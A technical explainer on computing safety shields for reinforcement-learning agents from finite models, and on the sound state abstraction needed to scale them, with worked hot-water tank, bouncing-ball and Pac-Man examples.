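# Sound state abstraction as the limit on scaling formally synthesized safety shields

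## How a shield is computed from a finite model

A shield is a runtime component that lets a learning agent take only actions that an analysis of a model has classified as safe. Engineers use shields mostly with reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) tries out actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and over many attempts learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions that earns a high total reward. The agent makes mistakes as it learns, and on a physical machine a mistake may break something or hurt someone. Penalties for unsafe actions make such mistakes rarer, but according to the survey article *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), they do not guarantee that even a fully trained agent will never choose an unsafe action.

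*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted shields to reinforcement learning from earlier work on control programs in general. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-shield checks the action the agent has chosen and replaces it with a safe one if necessary. For both kinds, the safe actions are normally computed from a model of the environment before the agent takes its first step.

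### The model and the specification

The usual model is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions and, for each state s and action a, a probability distribution P(s′ | s, a) over the next state s′. The MDP used for training also includes rewards, but the model used to compute the shield omits them, along with anything else that cannot affect safety. In the survey's running example, a delivery drone among buildings, the shield's model omits the temperature and the drone's destination.

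The other input is a safety specification, which requires that something bad never happens. Any violation can be detected after finitely many steps. For example, "the drone never hits a building" is a safety specification, but "the drone eventually arrives" is not, because no finite flight proves that the drone will never arrive. Safety specifications can also involve timing, such as requiring a valve to stay open for at least three seconds once it opens. Engineers often write them in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "at the next step".

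### Solving the safety game

Synthesis begins by turning the specification into an automaton, a state machine that follows the system step by step and enters an error state as soon as a violation occurs. The automaton keeps track of relevant past events, such as when a valve opened. That time determines whether closing the valve breaks the three-second rule, and it cannot be read from the water level alone.

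The next step combines the automaton with the model of the environment. Each state of the combined structure pairs a state of the automaton with a state of the model. The classical construction then discards the probabilities and treats every outcome the model permits, however unlikely, as a move available to an opponent. The result is a safety game, in which the agent picks actions, the environment picks outcomes, and the agent wins by never reaching an unsafe state.

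Some states are not themselves unsafe but already lost. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before the edge. To find all such states, the algorithm works backwards from the unsafe ones:

- D₀ is the set of unsafe states.
- Dₙ₊₁ is Dₙ together with every state in which each available action has at least one possible outcome in Dₙ.

In the drone example, wind can push the drone off course. From one cell next to a building, the wind can drive the drone into the wall whether it flies north or east, so the first round adds that cell. The second round adds cells from which the wind can force the drone into a cell from the first round, and so on outwards. When a round adds nothing, the computation has reached a fixpoint and stops. The remaining states form the winning region W, from which the agent can stay safe whatever the environment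 does.

In state s, the shield allows action a if every possible outcome of a lies in W. Every state in W has at least one such action, because the algorithm would otherwise have removed that state, so the agent never gets stuck. Checking one step ahead at runtime is therefore enough to guarantee safety over an infinite run.

Such a shield is also as permissive as its information allows. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) describes classical shields as safe and maximally permissive, meaning that they never interfere with a policy that already satisfies the specification. This assumes that the model matches the environment exactly. For models that only approximate the environment, Alshiekh and colleagues prove that whenever their shield blocks an action, there is some environment, consistent with the model and the observations so far, in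 which that action would carry a nonzero probability of a later violation whatever the agent did next. The real environment may be more benign, so a shield computed from a crude model can block harmless actions.

The game also counts as won for the agent once the real environment does something that the model rules out. Alshiekh and colleagues need this rule because the agent could otherwise lose through events that cannot happen in any environment fitting the model. The shield's guarantee therefore holds only if the model is sound, meaning that it includes every behaviour of the real system relevant to safety.

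### The hot-water tank

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a 100-litre hot-water storage tank. Up to 1 litre flows out each second, and when the inlet valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in. No one has modelled how the heater's energy use depends on the water level, so an agent learns the control policy. The specification requires the level to stay above 0 and below 100 litres, and the controller to hold each new valve setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

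Combining the specification automaton with the tank model gives a game of 602 states. All violations are merged into one error state, and all departures from the model into one state that the agent wins. A litre-by-litre model needs about this many states, because it has 100 levels, each with six valve conditions (open or closed, with the setting one second old, two seconds old or free to change), plus the two merged states.

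The resulting shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93. Nobody put that number into the specification. It follows from the worst case, in which water enters at 2 litres a second, none leaves, and the valve has to stay open for three seconds:

93 + 3 × 2 = 99, which is below 100.
94 + 3 × 2 = 100, which is a violation.

The backward computation arrives at the same limit. Suppose the model counts in whole litres. The first round marks as lost the states at levels 98 and 99 in which the hold rule still forces the valve to stay open, since two more litres bring the level to at least 100. The second round adds the states at 96 and 97 in which the valve must stay open for two more seconds. Opening a closed valve at level 94 could lead to level 96 with two seconds still to go, which is a lost state, so the shield blocks "open". The closed-valve state at level 94 stays in the winning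 region because the agent can leave the valve closed.

A similar calculation applies at the bottom of the tank. The shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4, because closing it guarantees three seconds without inflow, during which up to 3 litres may leave. That would leave the tank at 4 − 3 = 1, the lowest whole level above zero.

Synthesis took less than a second. In the experiments, agents with a shield reached an optimal policy markedly sooner than agents without one, though all of them eventually did.

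### Permitting a small risk

If a shield treats every possible outcome as an opponent's move, the winning region may be empty, for example when a gust of wind always has some tiny probability of throwing a drone into a wall. Probabilistic shields keep the probabilities in the model and accept some risk. The survey defines an action as safe if, after the agent takes it, the minimal probability of reaching an unsafe state within h steps is at most a threshold ε. "Minimal" means that the agent acts as safely as possible from then on.

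The computation resembles the backward search, with numbers in place of yes-or-no verdicts. Let p(s, h) be the minimal probability of reaching an unsafe state from s within h steps. It equals 1 if s is unsafe. It equals 0 if s is not unsafe and h = 0. In all other cases:

p(s, h) = the minimum over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · p(s′, h − 1), summed over all next states s′.

The sum for an action is that action's risk, which the shield compares with ε. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, package this computation as a Python library. The user supplies a finite model, a property such as "reach an unsafe state within 15 steps" and a threshold such as 0.05. The library computes the risk of every action in every state once, before training, and stores the results. If no action in a state meets the threshold, the library's pre-shield allows the least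 risky ones. Pranger and Könighofer concede that writing the model can take considerable effort and expertise.

The threshold can also depend on the risk of the safest available action. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018), the shield allows an action if δ times its risk does not exceed the risk of the safest action. With δ = 0.5 and a safest action that carries a 2% risk, the shield allows risks up to 4%. This shield always allows at least one action, even in a state where every action is high-risk.

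Jansen and colleagues limit the horizon to a finite number of steps for two reasons. Over an unlimited run, the probability of a violation is often 1 for every policy, which would make all actions look equally unsafe, and errors in an approximate model accumulate as the horizon grows. But a short horizon can miss dangers that lie further ahead. In their Pac-Man experiments, with a horizon of ten steps, the shield raised the share of games won from 4% to 84% in a small maze with one ghost. In the largest maze, with four ghosts, the agent won no games with or without the shield, because looking ten steps ahead does not keep the player from being encircled.

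A more basic weakness is that the usual probabilistic shield does not track the risks an agent has already taken. The survey describes an MDP in which the chance of disaster within four steps must not exceed 10%, and a policy meets this limit if it takes a certain risky action at most once. The shield allows that action at every step because the agent could always behave cautiously afterwards, so an agent that takes it every time exceeds the limit.

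Heck and colleagues show that no rule repairs this completely. Suppose an MDP moves to one of two states with equal probability, each state offers a harmless action and a fatal one, and the overall chance of disaster may be at most 50%. A policy that picks the fatal action in only one of the states is within the limit, so a maximally permissive shield would have to permit that action in both states. But it would then also permit the policy that picks the fatal action in both, which fails with certainty. The shield has information only about the branch that actually occurred, which is not enough to distinguish these policies. For probabilistic safety, then, designers have to give up part of the guarantee or part of the permissiveness. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps a strict guarantee during both training and use by adding information to each state of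 the MDP, which makes the model larger.

### Why the model must be finite

Both computations go through the model state by state and transition by transition, and the shield is in effect a table with an entry for each state. The level in a real tank varies continuously, so it can be 93.4 litres or 93.41, and a table can't have an entry for every possible level. Someone first has to group the levels into finitely many abstract states.

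Finiteness also ensures that the backward search ends. Each round either adds a state or ends the search, so a model with n states needs at most n rounds. On an infinite model, the search may never end. Suppose a counter can start at any whole number, the environment lowers it by one at each step, and zero is unsafe. The first round adds the state 1, the second adds 2, and the search goes on forever, even though every state clearly leads to zero. *Solving Infinite-State Games via Acceleration (Full Version)* (2023) discusses a game with this behaviour and solves the problem with a lemma that adds infinitely many states at once. Finding such lemmas automatically is hard, and no method can succeed in every case because solving infinite-state games is undecidable in general, as Heim and Dimitrova (2026) note in *Modular Attractor Acceleration in Infinite-State Games (Full Version)*. A probabilistic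 shield with a fixed horizon h needs only h rounds, but each round still has to cover every state.

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that the transition probabilities are known. Its method estimates each probability as an interval while the agent trains, and recomputes the shield as the intervals narrow. If the risk of an action lies between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a cautious shield blocks the action and an optimistic one allows it. The method still requires a known, finite set of states and a known graph of which states can follow which.

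Solving a finite model takes little computation. *Leveraging the Power of Graph Algorithms* (2022) gives the running time of the backward search as O(m) for a game graph with m edges. An implementation can achieve this by counting the actions not yet ruled out in each state, so that it handles each transition only a constant number of times. The probabilistic version takes time linear in the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon. Because both running times grow only linearly with the size of the model, a better solver would save little time.

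The difficulty is the size of the models. The full MDP for the classic Pac-Man maze in the 2018 experiments has roughly 10⁵⁰ states, because each dot may be present or eaten. Leaving out the dots, which do not affect whether a ghost catches the player, reduces this to about 10¹². That was still too many to process at once, so Jansen and colleagues solved many separate fragments of about a million states each. The largest maze took about six hours on a single processor thread. According to the survey, shields existed by 2025 for environments with billions of states, but real applications may need far more.

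## What makes an abstraction sound

Grouping concrete states into abstract states can make a model small enough to solve, but the shield then treats all the states in a group alike, even though they may behave differently. The shield's guarantee carries over to the real system only if the model includes enough transitions between groups to cover the behavior of every state in them, and labels a group safe only when every state in it is safe.

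### Transitions between cells

Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation*, give both conditions for continuous systems that a controller samples at fixed intervals. Let δ(s, a) be the set of concrete states the system may be in one interval after taking action a in state s. This is a set because disturbances such as wind make the outcome uncertain. An engineer divides the state space into finitely many cells without gaps or overlaps, and the abstraction map assigns each concrete state to the cell that contains it. Cell C has a transition to cell C′ under action a exactly when

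some concrete state s in C has an outcome in C′, that is, δ(s, a) ∩ C′ is not empty.

One such state is enough, even if it is not typical of its cell. A cell counts as safe, however, only if every state in it is safe.

The backward search then runs as before, but on cells instead of states, starting from the cells that are not safe. The cells left at the end form the winning region W.

In the hot-water tank, one such cell might cover levels from 93 litres up to but not including 94. With the valve open, the level rises by 0 to 2 litres a second, so this cell has transitions to itself and to the cells that begin at 94 and 95. With the valve closed, the level falls by up to 1 litre, so the transitions lead to the same cell and to the one that begins at 92.

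### Why safety on cells gives safety on states

Suppose a run starts in a concrete state whose cell lies in W. An induction over the steps of the run shows that it never reaches an unsafe state:

1. At step n, the system is in a state sₙ whose cell C lies in W.
2. Because C lies in W, the shield allows at least one action there. The agent picks an allowed action a.
3. The system moves to some state sₙ₊₁ in δ(sₙ, a). The cells leave no gaps, so sₙ₊₁ lies in some cell C′.
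4. The state sₙ lies in C and has an outcome in C′, so the model has a transition from C to C′ under a.
5. The shield allows a only if all transitions from C under a lead into W. Therefore C′ lies in W.
6. Every cell in W lies wholly inside the safe set, so sₙ₊₁ is safe, and the argument repeats from step 1.

The proof covers only the sampled moments. If the system can reach an unsafe state between two samples, the engineer has to handle that separately, for instance by adding a margin to the unsafe set.

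Step 4 requires the model to include every transition that a concrete state can make, so the proof can fail there if one is missing. Extra transitions that the real system cannot make do not invalidate the proof, because no step requires the model to exclude them.

### Extra transitions

A safe strategy may exist for the concrete states even when none exists for the cells, so the converse of the result is false. Brorholt and colleagues show this with an oscillator whose state circles the origin of a plane, around a disc-shaped obstacle. The only available action is to let it run. Any state outside the disc stays on its own circle and never hits the obstacle. On a grid of cells one unit wide, however, the search first discards the cells that overlap the disc, then repeatedly discards every cell containing a point that moves into a discarded one, until no cells remain.

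The model records which cell the system is in but not where in the cell, so it can follow a transition that ends at one edge of a cell with one that starts at the opposite edge, although no real run does this.

In the tank example, the effect grows with the size of the cells. In reality, opening the valve for the required three seconds is safe at any level below 94 litres. With cells ten litres wide, the model allows the level to rise from the 70s to the 80s in the first second, to the 90s in the second and beyond 100 in the third. Each jump is possible from some level in its cell, but no real tank can make all three in a row. The shield must still guard against this sequence, so it forbids opening the valve at 70 litres or above.

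With cells 25 litres wide, no safe action is left. The lowest of the four cells contains the level 0 and so counts as unsafe. From each of the other three, opening the valve might lead past 100 within three seconds. Keeping it closed is also unsafe, because in the model the level can drop by a whole cell every second until it reaches the lowest one. The search therefore removes every state, although the tank is no harder to control than before. An empty winning region is thus no evidence that a system is unsafe. *Approximately bisimilar symbolic models for nonlinear control systems* (2007) states more generally that if no controller exists for the finite model, nothing follows about the original system.

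### Missing transitions

Now suppose that the inlet valve can really deliver 3 litres a second, while the model still assumes at most 2. The shield allows the agent to open the valve at 93 litres. If no water leaves during the next three seconds, the level reaches

93 + 3 × 3 = 102 litres,

and the tank overflows. The correct limit would be 90, since 90 + 9 = 99. The shield wrongly allows opening at 91, 92 and 93 because the model has no transition from 93 to 96.

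This kind of error is also harder to notice. Extra transitions produce visible symptoms before deployment, such as a small winning region or an agent that can hardly act. When a transition is missing, synthesis succeeds and the shield looks permissive, which seems like a good result. Not every missing transition is harmful. The model also lacks the one from 50 to 53 litres, but both levels are far from danger.

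The correctness theorem of Alshiekh and colleagues does not cover such a tank. They represent the abstraction as an automaton that reads the agent's actions and the observations of the environment, and enters an error state when it reads something the abstraction rules out. The abstraction is valid only if no run of the real environment leads to that error state. Because the agent wins the safety game as soon as the automaton enters its error state, the proof shows only that the specification cannot be violated before the abstraction is. Safety is therefore permanent if the environment always conforms to the abstraction, but is not guaranteed after the first departure from it.

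After that departure, the agent has already won the game, so no action counts as unsafe and the shield allows every action. In the faulty tank, this happens as soon as the level rises from 93 to 96 in one second. The agent can then only hold the valve open and risk an overflow, or close it early and break the three-second rule. Even the harmless jump from 50 to 53 switches the protection off. A shield that looks up the current cell at each step, as in the method of Brorholt and colleagues, would keep using the entry for 53 litres. A designer using the construction of Alshiekh and colleagues could at least treat the departure as an alarm and hand control to a backup.

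"Minimal interference" also depends on the abstraction. Alshiekh and colleagues justify each blocked action with a hypothetical environment, which they build from the abstraction by giving everything it permits a positive probability. The coarser the abstraction, the more hostile this environment can be. Even the shield that forbids opening the valve at 70 litres interferes minimally by this standard, because it is compared only with other shields that must be safe in every environment the abstraction allows.

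### Simulation relations

Control theorists also compute controllers on finite models of continuous systems, and they define soundness as a relation between the model and the system. In a simulation relation, each concrete state is related to one or more abstract states, and every concrete transition has a matching transition in the model. Zamani, Pola and colleagues (2010), in *Symbolic models for nonlinear control systems without stability assumptions*, explain that controller design needs a different relation when an action can have several outcomes, because the environment may choose among them as an opponent would. *Symbolic Models for Nonlinear Control Systems* (2007) similarly criticizes an earlier notion of equivalence for not separating the inputs a controller chooses from disturbances.

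Alternating simulation distinguishes the actions a controller chooses from the outcomes it can't control. For every action available in an abstract state, each related concrete state must have an action whose every possible outcome is related to some outcome of the abstract action. An engineer can then convert a controller for the finite model into one for the real system. Zamani and colleagues prove that finite models with this property exist, at any desired precision and on any bounded region, for a wide class of nonlinear systems. Their main assumption is a bound on how far two trajectories can drift apart, given the distance between their starting points and the difference between their inputs.

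Alternating simulation is still too weak for a shield that looks up actions by cell, because it allows the concrete action to differ from the abstract one and to depend on the exact state. Reissig, Weber and Rungger (2015), in *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers*, give an example with two concrete states that share an abstract state. In one, input 1 leads to the target and input 0 leaves the system where it is; in the other, the effects are swapped. An alternating simulation exists because each state has an input that leads to the target, but a controller that receives only the abstract state cannot determine which input to use.

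There is a practical drawback as well. A controller converted through alternating simulation may have to run the finite model alongside the real system, and such a model can have millions of states and billions of transitions. Reissig and colleagues avoid both problems with the feedback refinement relation, which has two conditions:

- Every action that the model offers in an abstract state is available in all of its concrete partners.
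- If such an action can take a concrete state s to s′, then the model has a transition under the same action from each partner of s to each partner of s′.

*Compositional abstraction and safety synthesis using overlapping symbolic models* (2017) describes this relation as a special case of alternating simulation. In *Quantitative Implementation Strategies for Safety Controllers* (2017), a concrete state's partners are the cells that contain it. If the cells do not overlap, the second condition becomes the requirement used in step 4 of the proof. Brorholt and colleagues' model has exactly the transitions this condition requires, so no sound model on the same cells can have fewer.

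Reissig and colleagues prove that feedback refinement is sufficient for a controller to carry over to the real system by looking up the current cell. This holds for any specification, including requirements that something good eventually happens. They also prove that feedback refinement is necessary if every controller for the finite model is to produce, on the real system, only behaviour that it could also produce on the model. Because this condition covers all controllers, one particular shield may still keep a system safe despite a missing transition, as with the jump from 50 to 53 litres, but a designer would have to show that case by case.

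### Soundness when some risk is allowed

A probabilistic shield compares numerical risks with a limit, so it needs more from its model than a complete list of transitions. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings et al., 2026) proves a soundness theorem for this setting using robust MDPs, which replace each probability distribution with a set of possible ones and let an adversary pick the worst. The abstraction maps the states of the concrete model, of which there may be infinitely many, to a finite set of abstract states. The shield comes from the quotient, the smaller model built on those abstract states.

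Two concrete states may share an abstract state only if they have the same safety labels and available actions, and each action gives them identical sets of distributions over the next abstract states. These sets must be equal, whereas the condition for cells required only that nothing be missing. *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Luo and Baltieri, 2026) studies the corresponding equality for ordinary transition probabilities and calls it a strong requirement that many abstractions do not meet.

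The equality condition suits an abstraction that leaves out a variable with no effect on safety, such as the delivery drone's destination. A grid usually violates the condition. In the tank, a level of 93.9 litres is more likely to pass 95 within a second than a level of 93.1, although both lie in the same one-litre cell. An engineer can restore the equality by enlarging the sets of distributions until they are the same across the cell. The result is sound because the true distribution remains in every set, but the adversary gains options and the shield becomes more restrictive.

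The shield itself keeps a budget, the probability of violation that it can still permit. The budget starts at the overall limit p. For each abstract state, synthesis also computes a number β, an upper bound on the probability of a violation if the agent acts as safely as possible from there and the adversary does its worst. (The shield also tracks the specification automaton, so strictly speaking β depends on its state as well.) Together with each action, the agent assigns a budget to every possible next state. Two rules apply:

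- The budget of a state must be at least its β.
- The expected next budget, under the worst distribution in the set, must not exceed the current budget.

For example, a budget of 5% covers an action that is equally likely to lead to a state with a budget of 8% or one with a budget of 2%.

The second rule keeps the expected budget from rising above p. After a violation, β equals 1, so the first rule keeps the budget at 1. The expected budget at any step is therefore at least the probability that a violation has already occurred, so that probability cannot exceed p. The calculation uses only distributions over next abstract states, which are the same for every concrete state in a group, so the result for the finite quotient also holds for the original system. The theorem also shows that the agent always has a permitted choice. It requires β in the initial state to be at most p, since otherwise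 no starting budget satisfies the first rule.

Errors in the probabilities are also asymmetric. Underestimating a risk does the same damage as omitting a transition, while overestimating one makes the shield conservative. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues observed both effects in experiments with models learned from samples. Shields built on single best estimates often missed the required safety level when samples were few. Shields built on sets of distributions met that level but yielded less reward until the sample grew.

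### Why optimality needs more than soundness

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that their shield costs the agent little reward compared with the best safe policy. Let d be the largest gap between β and the exact minimal risk, let β₀ be the value of β in the initial state, and define

ε = d / (d + p − β₀).

If the total reward always lies between −B and B, the agent loses at most 2Bε, and nothing if β is exact. The theorem assumes that β₀ is strictly below p and that every abstract history (a sequence of abstract states and actions) corresponds to at most one possible concrete history.

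A variant of the drone example shows why the second assumption matters. Suppose half of all deliveries, chosen at random, are urgent, and a shortcut with a 20% crash risk is worthwhile only for those. The overall limit on crash risk is 10%, so a policy that takes the shortcut on every urgent delivery and on no others meets it exactly. But urgency does not affect how the drone flies, so the abstraction leaves it out, and urgent and ordinary deliveries have the same abstract history. The shield therefore has a budget of 10% in both cases and allows the shortcut on an urgent delivery with probability at most one half. If the abstract state included urgency, the agent could assign a budget of 20% to urgent deliveries and none to the rest.

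The shield is sound whether or not the assumption holds, and a violation reduces only the reward. Some abstractions meet the assumption without extra variables. For example, an abstraction of Pac-Man can leave out the dots because the player's past positions determine which dots are gone. An abstraction that omits a random variable is likely to violate the assumption, even if that variable affects only the reward.

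## Computing the transitions between abstract states

The soundness proof relies on a model that includes every transition a concrete state can make. Building this model requires finding the transitions for every pair of cell and action, even though each cell contains infinitely many states. Simple arithmetic is enough for the hot-water tank, because the minimum and maximum change in water level each second are known. But most physical systems follow differential equations, many of which have no closed-form solution.

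In such cases, a computer can still produce an outer bound, a set guaranteed to contain every state the system can reach from the cell by the end of one control period (the time between two decisions). The model then includes a transition from the cell to each cell that overlaps this set. A loose bound keeps the model sound but makes the shield more conservative.

### Bounding the successors of a cell

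Interval methods represent the possible states as a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each variable. They advance these limits in small time steps and always round outwards. This is fast, but a box cannot represent how one variable depends on another.

The oscillator that circles the origin shows the effect. In the example of Brorholt and colleagues, the control period is 1.2 time units, during which the state turns by 1.2 radians, or about 69 degrees. A square cell becomes a tilted square of the same size. The smallest upright box around it is wider than the cell by a factor of

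cos 1.2 + sin 1.2 ≈ 1.3.

If the method divides the period into ten steps and draws a new box around the previous one each time, every step widens the box by a factor of cos 0.12 + sin 0.12 ≈ 1.11, and the final box is 2.9 times as wide as the cell. Numerical analysts call this the wrapping effect. A box 1.3 cells wide overlaps at most 9 cells of a two-dimensional grid, while one 2.9 cells wide can overlap 16. Each additional transition may cause the backward search to discard the cell.

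Zonotopes avoid this particular loss. A zonotope consists of all points

c + α₁g₁ + … + αₖgₖ, with each αᵢ between −1 and 1,

where c is the centre and the vectors gᵢ determine the shape. In the plane, it is a polygon whose opposite sides are parallel. To apply a linear map such as a rotation, a program only has to transform c and the vectors, so the tilted square stays exact. But disturbances add new vectors at every step, and the program eventually has to merge them into fewer, larger ones. Nonlinear dynamics also bend the set into a shape that no zonotope matches. The program then uses a linear approximation and enlarges the result by a bound on the error.

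Another approach is to simulate a single trajectory from the centre of the cell and bound how far other trajectories from the cell can get from it. This requires a Lipschitz constant L, which bounds the difference between the rates of change at two states, per unit of distance between them. Two trajectories that start a distance r apart are then at most e^(Lt) · r apart after time t. For the oscillator, L = 1, so the bound grows by a factor of e^1.2 ≈ 3.3 in one period. The true distance does not grow, but L does not distinguish between states that separate and states that turn together.

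Growth bounds refine this idea by tracking a separate radius for each variable. When an object falls freely for 0.1 seconds, an uncertainty of 1 m/s in its velocity stays the same and adds 0.1 metres to the uncertainty in its height. Smaller cells reduce all these errors in absolute terms but increase the number of pairs to compute.

### Bounces and other jumps

Sudden changes such as collisions are harder to bound than smooth motion. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) uses a bouncing ball as its main example, and the shield-synthesis tool *Uppaal Coshy* (2025) also uses it.

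The ball's state is its height and velocity. When the ball hits the ground, it rebounds with a random 85% to 97% of its speed. Every 0.1 seconds, a player decides whether to hit it. A hit works only if the ball is at least 4 metres high and not falling faster than 4 m/s. It speeds a falling ball up to 4 m/s and sends a rising ball down at 4 m/s plus 90% to 100% of its former upward speed.

The shield has to prevent the ball from going dead, which means being at most 1 centimetre above the ground and moving at no more than 1 m/s. The agent loses one point per hit, so it also tries to hit the ball rarely. Without a shield, the agent learned an unsafe strategy even though it lost 1,000 points for every dead ball.

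A ball falling at 3 m/s from a height between 0.3 and 0.4 metres drops about 0.35 metres in 0.1 seconds of free fall. If it starts below that height, it hits the ground and ends the period moving upwards at 3.2 to 3.9 m/s, but if it starts above, it is still falling at nearly 4 m/s. A single box around both groups would also cover every velocity in between, including zero at ground level, so the model would contain an impossible transition to a dead ball. To avoid this, a program has to work out which part of the set of starting states reaches the ground and when, follow the two parts separately, and allow for every possible rebound speed.

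Brorholt and colleagues show that, if the ball bounces at most once per period, one can write the exact condition for a transition as a logical formula over the real numbers. An algorithm can decide such formulas, but it may need doubly exponential time. The problem becomes undecidable if the dynamics include trigonometric functions.

They therefore computed outer bounds with JuliaReach, a program for reachability analysis, which had to divide each control period into 100 time steps. On a grid of 3.6 million cells, the computation took 41 hours and 5 minutes. Each bound took only about 20 milliseconds on average, but with two possible actions per cell, there were 7.2 million bounds to compute.

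Coarser settings did not solve the problem. With time steps twice as long, the computation still took 24.5 hours, and the ball's initial state fell outside the winning region. With cells twice as wide in each dimension, JuliaReach could not establish that any safe strategy existed. The example even favours this approach, because the ball's motion between bounces is linear.

### What happens between control instants

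Brorholt and colleagues' model, like the soundness proof, covers only the control instants. A drone that flies at 10 m/s and makes a decision every 0.1 seconds travels one metre between instants, so it could pass through a thinner wall without a violation in the model.

A safety margin can ensure safety between control instants. Every moment lies within half a period of some control instant, so the drone is never more than 0.05 s × 10 m/s = 0.5 m from a checked position. If the engineer enlarges every obstacle by half a metre on all sides, safety at the control instants implies safety between them, but the drone loses some space that was safe. A more precise method, which takes more computation, bounds all the states that the system passes through during the period and requires that none of them is unsafe.

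The model can also record violations. In the version of the ball used for *Uppaal Coshy*, a ball that hits the ground too slowly enters a state called Stop, which the shield must keep it from reaching. As long as the ball cannot leave Stop, a check at the next control instant will detect the violation.

### Sampling instead of bounding

To avoid the computation that guaranteed bounds require, Brorholt and colleagues simulate from selected points. In each cell, they pick n evenly spaced points per dimension, simulate each action from every point for one control period, and record the cells where the simulations end. The ball's state has two dimensions, so n = 4 gives 16 starting points per cell. The random rebound can be sampled as an extra dimension, or the simulation can use the worst case, which for the ball is the weakest rebound.

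On the grid that took JuliaReach 41 hours, this method produced a shield in 19 minutes, about 130 times faster. (In their 2024 paper on changing coordinates, Brorholt and colleagues repeat both times but give the ball's grid as 520,000 cells. The 2023 results list 3.6 million for these runs.)

Every transition found in this way is real, but others may be missing. Suppose the tank's level can rise by at most 1.2 litres a second, and the sample points in the cell from 93 to 94 litres are 93.25 and 93.75. The simulations reach at most 94.95 litres, so the model has no transition to the cell that begins at 95. But a tank at 93.9 litres can reach 95.1. Adding sample points makes such gaps smaller but does not rule them out.

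The soundness theorem therefore no longer applies. Sampling does not prove that an agent stays safe if it starts in the winning region and takes only allowed actions, nor does it establish an upper bound on the probability of a violation for any agent that might use the shield. Brorholt and colleagues expect the shields to work in practice because dense sampling can be accurate and a model made of cells often tolerates small errors.

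They tested this in two ways. First, they drew 100 million random states of the ball, simulated a random action from each, and checked whether the model contained the resulting transitions. With three points per dimension and cells no wider than 1, it contained over 99% of them. A two-minute run of 1,200 decisions could still include about a dozen unmodelled steps, though most of these need not be dangerous.

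The second test measured safety directly by having an agent that chose actions at random play a million episodes under the shield. Brorholt and colleagues preferred a random agent because a trained one might avoid danger by itself and so barely test the shield. They found an unsafe run with cells 0.02 wide and two points per dimension, but none with at least four points per dimension or with cells 0.01 wide.

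A million episodes without a violation imply, with 99% confidence, that an episode is safe with a probability of at least about 99.9995%. Brorholt and colleagues report this figure for their other case studies, but they report 99.9999% for the ball, which would require roughly five million episodes without a violation. Both figures are for a random agent in the simulator. A trained agent may delay each hit until the last possible moment, because hits are penalized, and so visit the edge of the winning region far more often.

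Their results for a voltage converter show that a shield can pass this test even though its model is unsound. On a coarse grid with two sample points per dimension, their shield caused no violations. With three or four points on the same grid, the initial state fell outside the winning region. Since every sampled transition is real, a sound model on that grid would also have excluded the initial state. The shield that passed existed only because its model lacked some transitions. Brorholt and colleagues propose verifying the finished strategies with formal methods in future work.

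### Learning unknown probabilities

The methods so far assume that the engineer knows the dynamics or has an accurate simulator, and they establish only which transitions are possible. A probabilistic shield also needs the probability of each transition. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues treat these probabilities as unknown and estimate them from samples.

For each state-action pair, they draw N samples and count how often each next state occurs. From each count, they compute a Clopper-Pearson interval, a range that contains the true transition probability with confidence 1 − τ. The upper limit is the transition probability at which a count this low or lower would occur with probability τ/2. The lower limit is defined the same way for a count this high or higher. The intervals define the sets of distributions for the robust MDP.

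The shield's guarantee requires all the intervals to be correct at once. With ψ transitions, the probability that at least one interval is wrong is at most ψτ. A model with 1,000 abstract states and 4 actions has up to

1,000 × 4 × 1,000 = 4,000,000

transition probabilities. For an overall confidence of 95%, each interval may therefore fail with a probability of at most

τ = 0.05 / 4,000,000 = 1.25 × 10⁻⁸.

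If a transition never occurs in N samples, the upper limit P on its probability solves (1 − P)^N = τ/2. With 20,000 samples, P ≈ 0.00094. With only 10 samples, P ≈ 0.85, so the data rule out almost nothing. Collecting 20,000 samples for every pair takes 80 million samples.

Even a probability of 0.00094 matters, because the adversary can use it at every step. If the unseen transition leads straight to an unsafe state, the risk of a violation is about 9% after 100 steps and 61% after 1,000. The problem is worse for a classical shield, which counts every possible outcome regardless of its probability. Such a shield would have to allow for a jump from any state to an unsafe one, because no finite number of samples proves a transition impossible.

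Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore rely on information from outside the data. In some experiments they supply the graph of possible transitions, and in others they assume that every possible transition has at least a known minimum probability p_min. If p_min is 0.01, the chance of missing such a transition in 20,000 samples is 0.99^20,000, which is less than 10⁻⁸⁷.

Their formal criterion adds up the lower limits for all observed outcomes of a pair. If the sum exceeds 1 − p_min, too little probability remains for an unseen transition. In the example above, with p_min = 0.01, an action that always has the same outcome meets this criterion after about 1,900 samples. An action with two equally likely outcomes needs more than 300,000, because the uncertainty in both intervals lowers the sum.

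A minimum probability is plausible in a game with a few discrete random events. It is harder to justify for a grid over a continuous space, where the possible outcomes may overlap only a tiny corner of a neighbouring cell, so the probability of landing there can be arbitrarily small.

The experiments covered two variants each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and Pac-Man, with between 10 and 20,000 samples per state-action pair and an overall confidence of 95%. For comparison, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also built shields from point estimates, which treat the observed frequency as the true probability. These shields often missed the required safety level, even with a moderate number of samples and sometimes while the agent earned high rewards. Rare events partly explain these failures. If an action leads to disaster with a probability of 5%, there is about a 60% chance that ten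 samples will include no disasters, which makes the estimated risk zero.

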